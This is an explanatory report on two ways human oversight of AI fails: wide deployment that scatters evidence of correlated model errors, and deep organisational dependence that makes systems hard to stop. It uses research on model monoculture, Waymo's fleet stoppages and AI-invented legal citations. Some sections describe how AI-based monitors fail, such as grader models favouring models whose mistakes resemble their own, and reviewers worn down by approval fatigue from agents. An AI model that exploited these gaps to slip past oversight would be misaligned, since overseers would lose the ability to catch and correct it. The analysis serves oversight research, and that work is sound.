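# Widespread AI and Deeply Embedded AI: Two Ways Human Oversight Fails

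## What do breadth and depth mean, and what counts as an oversight failure?

Human oversight is people's ability to notice when an AI system is going wrong and to correct, stop or replace it in time. Laws and company policies rely on oversight because testing before release cannot cover every situation a system will meet. Oversight can fail because a system runs in more places than anyone can watch well, which is a failure of breadth. It can also fail because an organisation depends so heavily on one system that its staff can no longer check it, switch it off or do without it, which is a failure of depth.

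Suppose a thousand small firms each use an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. All the assistants run on the same model, and each firm's owner stopped reading the replies after the first month. Then the assistants start quoting the wrong return period. Any of the owners could switch the assistant off in a minute and answer the emails themselves, but none do, because each gets only one or two complaints and dismisses them.

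Now suppose a single hospital admits all its patients through an AI system, which assigns beds, orders the first tests and alerts the wards. One morning it starts sending patients to the wrong wards. The nurses notice within minutes, but they cannot switch the system off because the hospital got rid of its paper forms years ago, the clerks who knew how to run admissions by hand have left, and ambulances keep arriving.

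### The four steps of oversight

Oversight takes four steps. People have to notice a problem, understand what it is and how far it reaches, intervene by correcting or stopping the system, and recover. Recovering means doing the work some other way until the system is fit to use again or has been replaced.

Noticing, understanding and intervening have close counterparts in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which describes a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Its example is a tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A radiologist spots a false alarm, judges it a danger to the patient and overrides it, which is real-time oversight. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans, which is systemic oversight, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool. The thousand firms have no systemic oversight, because it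 is nobody's job to look across them.

Recovery gets less attention. Gaube and colleagues include handover, in which people take over when the AI fails, but they rank it as the least demanding form of effective oversight. That ranking suits a tool whose users still do the same job alongside it, but not the hospital, where handover is the hardest part.

European law has a similar gap. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The article does not require anyone to keep the work going afterwards. A safe state is easy to picture for an email assistant, but it is less clear that one exists for hospital admissions, because patients keep arriving. These duties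 do not yet apply. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the law lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

Breadth first makes a fault harder to notice. It then makes the fault harder to understand, because nobody can tell whether ten firms have it or all thousand without looking across them. Each firm can still easily stop its assistant and answer emails by hand. Depth first makes it harder to recover, and the earlier steps then become harder in reverse order. If staff cannot work without the system, stopping it also stops their work, and once the people who knew the job have gone, fewer of those who remain can tell what the system is doing wrong.

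*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to list four things an effective overseer needs: causal power (the means to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (which a tired person lacks), and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). The firm's owner has causal power without epistemic access, and the nurse is in the opposite position.

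### Oversight and control

Researchers disagree about whether stopping a system belongs to oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures set up before a system runs or applied while it runs, such as programmed limits or a person who must approve each action. Oversight, for them, happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and includes audits, accident reports and appeals against automated decisions. Control is meant to prevent a failure, while oversight is meant to detect it, repair it or give managers a reason to prevent the next one. They call the two together "supervision".

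The distinction between oversight and control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system if it consists of the production line alone, but is part of its control if the system includes both. They also allow for "active" oversight, in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something goes wrong.

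Others use "oversight" to cover all of this. Gaube and colleagues include intervention in their definition, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding. The four steps follow this wider usage, so they are closer to what Manheim and Homewood call supervision than to what they call oversight. The narrower distinction still matters because copying a system also copies the limits its developer set in advance, but not a reviewer's attention.

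### Measuring breadth and depth

Breadth of deployment is the number of separate places or copies in which an AI system runs, regardless of what it does in each. The simplest measure is the number of instances. The share of instances that run the same model indicates how many could inherit a single fault, but how often they err together must be measured separately. The number of instances per reviewer compares the size of the deployment with the number of people available to oversee it.

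If each of the thousand assistants sends 40 emails a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to read each one, reading them all takes about 1,333 hours a day, which would require about 190 reviewers working seven hours each. Five reviewers would each oversee 200 assistants and have time to read only 210 of their 8,000 daily emails, or under 3%.

Instances of AI are hard to count. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, points out that the share of US firms reporting AI use is 7% when the survey question covers producing goods or services, and 17% when it covers any business function. Because one firm may hold many AI applications, Castellacci proposes counting applications, each defined as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose. A US federal inventory lists 3,611 of them. Counting applications can still understate breadth, since one application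 may run in thousands of copies. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, may have no count at all, and Manheim and Homewood note that such developers generally have no oversight of what others deploy.

Counting instances per reviewer also leaves out how much each instance produces. A single AI agent, a model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, can produce more than a person can read. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. One agent can therefore exhaust its reviewer even without breadth, so where agents are in use it makes sense to count actions per reviewer as well.

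Depth of integration is the extent to which one organisation's critical work depends on an AI system. Its measures are the share of critical steps that require the system, the permissions the system has, and the time staff would need to resume the work by hand. If assigning a patient a hospital bed takes ten critical steps and nine of them require the system, the share is 90%. Permissions range from reading records to recommending a ward to ordering tests and moving patients without human approval.

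The time needed to resume work is informative only when compared with how long the work can wait. A hospital has a deep system if it needs six hours to set up paper admissions but its emergency patients can wait only thirty minutes. A payroll system that takes three days to replace by hand may be shallow if wages are not due for two weeks. A system can also rank differently on permissions than on the other two measures. An agent with wide access to a firm's files can do great damage before anyone stops it, even if the firm could manage well without it the next day.

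Breadth is separate from how closely AI is supervised. A bank might run 5,000 copies of a model that reads invoices and have a clerk confirm every payment, while a small charity might ignore the one system it has. The thousand firms combine breadth with neglect. Breadth makes neglect more likely because it makes close supervision expensive, but an organisation that is willing to pay can oversee many deployments well.

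Breadth and depth also vary independently of each other, which gives four situations. The examples are invented.

| | Shallow: the work can go on without the system | Deep: critical work stops without the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Few deployments** | One museum drafts its picture captions with a chatbot | One hospital admits every patient through one AI system |
| **Many deployments** | A thousand small firms answer customers' emails with the same assistant | Most hospitals in a country admit patients through the same AI system |

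Both scales are continuous, and a system can move along them without anyone deciding it should. For example, the email assistant becomes more deeply embedded each time a firm lays off the person who used to answer its emails.

### Where the two ideas come from

Breadth and depth are not an established pair of terms in research on oversight. The closest equivalent is economists' distinction between the extensive margin (whether a firm adopts a technology) and the intensive margin (how much an adopter uses it). *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, finds that no single measure captures the intensive margin, and uses "breadth" for the spread of weekly users across one firm's workforce. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tracks "deep" adoption, meaning AI that performs tasks within business processes, and reports a rise from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025. Oversight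 depends on whether a firm could stop using the system, which neither study measures.

The concern about breadth owes most to work on monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models built from the same parts. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a field of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In its model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, with accuracy θ_H, or an algorithm available to both, with accuracy θ_A. If both use the algorithm, their rankings are identical, so the firm that hires second must take its second choice. If each uses its own human evaluator, the two rankings often have different candidates at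 the top, and the second firm can then still hire its first choice.

The result requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings π and σ disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first must be worth more on average than the one ranked second: E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under these conditions, for any human accuracy θ_H there is some higher algorithmic accuracy θ_A at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. The harm arises when the algorithm is more accurate than the humans but not by enough, since a near-perfect ranking would serve both firms well. Oversight is difficult here because neither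 firm has a malfunction to notice.

How much such losses matter is open to dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

The idea of depth goes back further, to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and that automation makes people worse at both jobs. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. An automatic controller can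 also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. Operators need those skills when something has already gone wrong and they have to be better than average. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build one, but a person who steps in during an emergency does not have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The paper draws on earlier studies of process plants and flight decks and reports no new experiment. Mitchell and colleagues now apply its argument to AI agents.

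Bainbridge saw that the difficulty depends on whether a process can be stopped. Automation can shut down a plant when doing so is cheap, but it can't stop an aircraft in flight. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this property half of a theory of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, defines a system as tightly coupled when its processes allow no delay, its steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only substitutes are those that designers provided. A system is complex when small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The operators at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any one of the four failures by itself, but when all four coincided, they made matters worse by following their training.

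Depth corresponds to tight coupling more than to complexity. Perrow uses a dam as an example of a system that is tightly coupled but not complex. When part of a dam fails, people can understand the failure but may still be unable to do anything about it. AHRQ, the US agency for health care research and quality, notes that many health care organisations would count as complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals would also count as tightly coupled.

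The theory has limits as a guide to AI. Perrow held that accidents of this kind are rare and that ordinary, preventable failures of single components are far more common. The entry counts even Chernobyl and Bhopal as avoidable. High Reliability Theory, a rival school, puts more faith in training and learning from experience. But Perrow's account identifies a problem with any deeply embedded system, which is deciding who should have the authority to stop it. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by people close enough to the work to understand an unexpected failure. In the hospital, the ward nurse is the first to see the misdirected patients, but the director can better judge how a shutdown would affect everyone else.

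## When many deployments share a model, do they fail together?

Suppose each of the thousand email assistants has a 1% chance of misstating its firm's return period on any given day. On average ten will fail each day whether or not their failures are connected, but the connection affects how much the daily count varies. If the assistants fail independently, the count has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 3. Almost every day then brings fewer than 20 failures, and the chance of a day with 30 is less than one in a million. If the assistants always fail together, none fail on 99 days out of 100 and all thousand fail on the remaining day, which gives a standard deviation of about 100.

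An inspector who checked every assistant every day for three months would see about 900 failures if the assistants failed independently. If they always failed together, the inspector would have a 40% chance of seeing none, and might then conclude that the system was safe.

### The effect of correlation

Real deployments fall between these extremes. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

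Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

Here N is the number of deployments, p is the chance that any one of them fails, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each deployment adds p(1−p) to the variance in the number of failures, and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs adds another ρp(1−p). Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, even a weak correlation matters when there are many deployments. With a thousand deployments and a correlation of only 0.01, the pairs add about ten times as much variance as the individual deployments do.

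The same quantity gives the effective number of independent systems:

Effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

The effective number is how many fully independent systems would have a failure rate that varies as much as that of the N deployments. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 it stays below ten however many deployments there are.

| Correlation ρ | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | Effective number out of 1,000 |
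|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 83 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

Deployments that share a fault fail at the same time only if something triggers the fault in all of them at once. If the assistants all get an unusual kind of refund wrong, the errors will appear one firm at a time, as customers happen to ask, whereas a shared mistake about the rules for Christmas returns will cause errors at every firm in the same week. Most experiments give models the same questions and measure only whether they make the same mistakes, so the results are probably an upper limit on how correlated failures will be in deployments with varied inputs.

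### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong answers, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

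Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer and when they were more accurate. On Helm, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A buyer cannot always tell from the developers' names which models are alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any link between them.

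Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been weak candidates whom every firm would have rejected even with perfect rankings, because the firms all had the same job description.

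Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Their measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

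The similarity measure is 0 when two models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and it rises towards 1 as they become interchangeable. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

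This is a problem when one model is used to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after controlling for the graded models' accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

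### What ten copies are worth

Copies of a single model have more in common than models from different developers, but they can still disagree because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how much they disagree in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, participants bet on answers and the price serves as their combined forecast. This works best when the participants' errors cancel out. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on sets of fifty questions that each had one right and one wrong answer.

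The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula, ten copies were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time. It did no better with forty copies than with five. When Begin and colleagues compared models from four different families, the correlation between families was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones.

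These figures are probably towards the high end. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which many models absorb from the same sources, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the correlation. All the copies also answered the same questions. A thousand email assistants answering different customers would have a lower correlation, except when many customers ask about the same thing.

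### Programs that fail the same tests

Engineers have tried for decades to keep programs from failing together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea by having 27 programmers each write software that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Human-written programs can therefore fail together too, so a fair comparison sets AI against people who also share textbooks and habits.

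*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, then ran the 48 that passed an initial screen on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

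Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three that followed the majority. But much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the single-program failures. Voting did little against the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

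Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and discarded solutions that failed basic checks. A majority vote among five of the remaining solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference.

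Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed less like other models, which conflicts with Kim and Goel's finding that stronger models fail more alike. The difference may lie in the tasks. Strong models that get a multiple-choice question wrong are likely to choose the same answer, the most plausible wrong one. A program can go wrong in many more ways, and a strong model that avoids the common mistakes may make only unusual ones. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, so their result is little evidence about the hardest tasks. It is therefore too early to say that better models will always fail more alike, although copies of the same strong model still failed alike in this study.

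### Why models share errors

Different models can make the same errors for several reasons. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on using AI to write and test software, lists overlapping training data, a common base model, similar training procedures and the same surrounding tools. Buying from a second vendor changes some of these, but the training data often still overlaps because developers use much of the same public text and code.

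Models trained on the same data can fail together on people the data leaves out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses several models trained on one dataset that contains nobody from a small group of qualified applicants. Nothing in the data distinguishes these applicants from unqualified ones, so every model may reject them, however accurate it is overall. If the group makes up a fraction q of the population, the chance that a dataset of n people includes none of them is (1−q)ⁿ. For a group of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% with a dataset of a thousand people and below 1% with five thousand.

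Cohen and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from errors caused by randomness in training. Retraining on the same data with a new random start can remove an error caused by an unlucky start, but it cannot add the people missing from the data. A thousand firms that each trained their own model on the same incomplete records could therefore all turn away the same applicant.

Training methods can also make copies of a model more likely to err together. After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further on people's choices between pairs of answers, which is called preference optimisation. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after this step. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. They attribute the rise to copies settling on the same preferred answer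 where they previously gave a range of answers. Accuracy in the larger version also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a developer who skipped the step to make copies more varied would give up much of what it achieves.

Even systems that share no parts can fail together if some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem uses an equation from earlier research on software reliability to describe a builder that introduces flaws and a checker that misses them:

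Chance that a flaw escapes = (builder's average error rate × checker's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the builder and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose a fifth of tasks are hard, the builder introduces a flaw in half of those, and the checker would miss half of the flaws. Neither fails on easy tasks, so each has an average failure rate of 10%. Undetected flaws remain in 5% of tasks, not the 1% you would get by multiplying the two rates, because both fail only on the hard tasks. This can happen even if the builder and the checker share no training data or components.

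### How much of the agreement is just difficulty?

The role of hard cases has led to a dispute about whether researchers have measured monoculture at all. Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the baselines used by Kim and Goel are too simple because they account for each model's accuracy but not each question's difficulty. Even unrelated models tend to pass the same easy questions and fail the same hard ones. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped start research on algorithmic monoculture.

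Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a model from educational testing, in which

Chance that a model answers correctly = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d sets how hard the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that turns the total into a probability. Any agreement between models beyond what this formula predicts counts as monoculture. Adding question difficulty removed most of the apparent excess agreement on Helm, and for some pairs of models the excess changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

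But this baseline can also hide monoculture. Researchers usually have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if the models are nearly identical, a question they all miss because of a shared weakness will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. When they added models from other developers, they found more excess agreement among the OpenAI models, because the added models could answer some of the questions that had seemed hard. An auditor who tested only the thousand identical email assistants could likewise wrongly conclude that they fail independently.

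Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone cannot determine which baseline is right. They leave open whether the Helm models form a monoculture. They conclude that some monoculture exists on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes a wider range of developers, because the models there form two clusters that correspond to who made them, not to which subjects they are good at.

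The objection is strongest against claims about why different models agree. It applies to the 115 joint failures that Ron and colleagues expected, because that figure assumes no input is harder than another. It is weaker against comparisons in which all the models answer the same questions. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different families on the same test, and general differences in question difficulty cannot explain that gap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) also offers evidence that differences between models matter. In that study, 38 models answered open-ended prompts, and a compression program estimated how much structure their responses shared. Pairs of models whose responses shared less structure gave the same wrong answer somewhat less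 often on ten unrelated tests, even after adjusting for accuracy and for how often other models chose the same wrong answers.

For someone overseeing a deployment, the number of failures matters more than their cause. If a hard question reaches all thousand assistants on the same morning, all thousand may get it wrong, and the staff who handle complaints will have as much work as if a shared blind spot had caused the errors. The cause matters when an organisation chooses a remedy, because switching some firms to another model will not help with a question that every model gets wrong.

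### Do AI errors spread to people?

People can catch a shared error only if they do not adopt it themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which barely changed when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

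That figure is less alarming than it looks, because part of the correlation comes from how Spiro defines an error. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 0 or 1, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Two people who had never met would have perfectly correlated errors if they both answered 50% to every question. The figure of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters comes from other research, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. However, all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, which is clearer evidence of a common bias.

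Spiro then looked for that bias in people's forecasts. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 179 of the Metaculus questions were open both before and after its release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave, but they also moved towards what happened. Once Spiro controlled for this, the remaining influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had less reason than most people to copy an AI. Spiro also found that the subjects on which people and models went wrong were more alike before ChatGPT than afterwards. The comparison covers only five subject categories,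 too few to show a trend, but it is consistent with the models having learned some of their biases from people. If so, a human reviewer could share a model's biases without ever having used it.

### Waymo's driverless fleet

Even where a shared system spreads errors, it may be better than the alternatives. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics believe. They accept that several different algorithms can provide more information than one shared algorithm, but only if the shared one is about as good as each of the others. Suppose a thousand email assistants each handle one task a day. If they share a model that fails 1% of the time, they will cause ten failures a day on average, compared with thirty if they are independent and each fails 3% of the time. A firm that cares only about the total should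 choose the shared model, but a firm that could not survive all thousand failing on the same day might not.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a real-world example of this trade-off. By the company's own analyses, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But a low average injury rate doesn't measure how many cars might stop working at the same time.

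On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars standing in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes ask the company to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the company received more requests for confirmation than it could handle, Smart Cities Dive reported.

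The variance formula shows how such a system can work well for months and then fail in an afternoon. Suppose a thousand cars each have a 1% chance of needing help at any moment. If the requests are independent, a team that can handle twenty at once will almost always be enough. If a power cut makes the requests arrive together, the same team may face hundreds, and each car waiting for an answer also blocks the road for others. Asking a person to confirm is a sensible precaution for one car, but in this case it became a shared point of failure.

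Failures at construction zones appeared more gradually. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has an entry for Waymo cars that entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) dates the entry to April 2026. Roadworks start at different times, so a weakness shared across the fleet showed up in one place and then another. Someone watching a single city might have taken each case for an isolated mistake.

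On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

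Because Waymo controls its whole fleet, it could withdraw its cars from freeways in four states with one decision after some of them had driven into roadworks. No regulator could do that with thousands of human drivers. Waymo used the same control during the power cut, when it told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it sent every car an update for handling large power cuts. Updates like this can apply a lesson from one city in all the others without retraining drivers one by one.

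Waymo found it easier to stop the fleet than to fix the fault. The November pause was the second time in 2026 that it had halted freeway rides in California over safety, and it came seven months after the construction-zone incident in the database. Central updates also carry a risk, since a faulty one can reach every car as quickly as a good one.

The thousand email firms have this advantage if they all use the model through its developer's service. The developer can then correct or withdraw the model for all of them, provided somebody reports the wrong return period. If each firm has downloaded its own copy, every copy has the same fault, but each firm has to find and fix it separately.

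## What goes unnoticed when deployments outnumber the people watching them?

Suppose a fault in the shared model makes each of the thousand email assistants misstate the return period exactly once. Each firm's owner reads 1% of the replies and recognises half of the mistakes in them, so any one owner has a 0.5% chance of catching the fault. Across all thousand firms, about five owners will catch it. The chance that at least one does is

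Chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − rc)ᴺ

Here r is the share of outputs that people review, c is the share of faults they recognise in what they read, and N is the number of times the fault occurs. With these figures, the chance that somebody has seen the fault is about 99%, though any particular owner almost certainly hasn't. Wide deployment therefore produces evidence of the fault quickly but scatters it among many owners. A single firm would have to make the mistake 139 times before its owner had an even chance of catching it at least once.

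Scattered evidence helps only if someone collects it. If one in ten owners who catch the mistake report it to the model's developer, the chance that the developer hears of it at all falls to 39%, and the chance of two or more reports, which might suggest a pattern, is 9%. An owner can meet the firm's needs by correcting the email, without reporting the mistake.

The 99% figure also assumes that owners miss mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the fault is equally likely to be one that every owner would recognise or one that no owner would. The expected number of catches is still five, but the chance of at least one is only 50%, because adding more owners doesn't help if none of them would recognise the fault.

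### Invented citations in court filings

Courts have a version of this problem, although their filings get much closer scrutiny than a shop's emails. A judge reads each filing, and an opponent usually stands to gain by finding a mistake in it. Even so, both lawyers and people representing themselves have cited legal precedents in court that language models invented.

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was only alleged. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He doesn't try to count the false citations that nobody challenged. In October, Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries,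 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

Fortune (2026) reported that such cases appeared two or three times a month before Charlotin began logging them, and around five times a day by May 2026. The number has since fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

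He may be right, but the fall is less certain than it looks, because decisions often reach the database late. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025. Roughly 230 older cases must have been added since then, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

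The count also depends on how many errors people catch. If the share they caught had dropped from 50% to 41%, that alone would explain the fall from 462 to 376. There is some reason to suspect such a drop. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often involves false quotations. These are harder to catch than invented cases, because someone has to read the real case to find that a quotation is not in it, whereas a quick search will show that a case does not exist.

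### Who caught the errors, and how late

Opposing lawyers can catch AI errors quickly. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case with several inaccurate citations and misquotations of the US Bankruptcy Code. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed them out, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge on 18 April.

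This kind of checking costs money, and the side that made the mistake does not always pay for it. In one New York case, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, after they tried to collect from him directly and got the "runaround", according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An opponent with a smaller budget might not have checked the citations.

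Errors can last much longer in a ruling. India's National Company Law Tribunal, which hears insolvency cases, cited several Supreme Court judgments in an order against Essel Infraprojects. Atherton dates the incident to 28 August 2024. Lawyers for the company's suspended director later told the Supreme Court that they could verify only two of the judgments. Charlotin's entry for the Supreme Court case is dated 5 May 2026, about 20 months after the incident. At that point the use of AI was still only alleged, and the court had asked for a list of the disputed citations.

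Other decision-makers have made the same mistake. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In a Georgia murder appeal, Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI, and the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. Judges and arbitrators are supposed to check what the parties tell them. When they adopt an invented case, the losing side may be the only one with a reason to check whether it exists.

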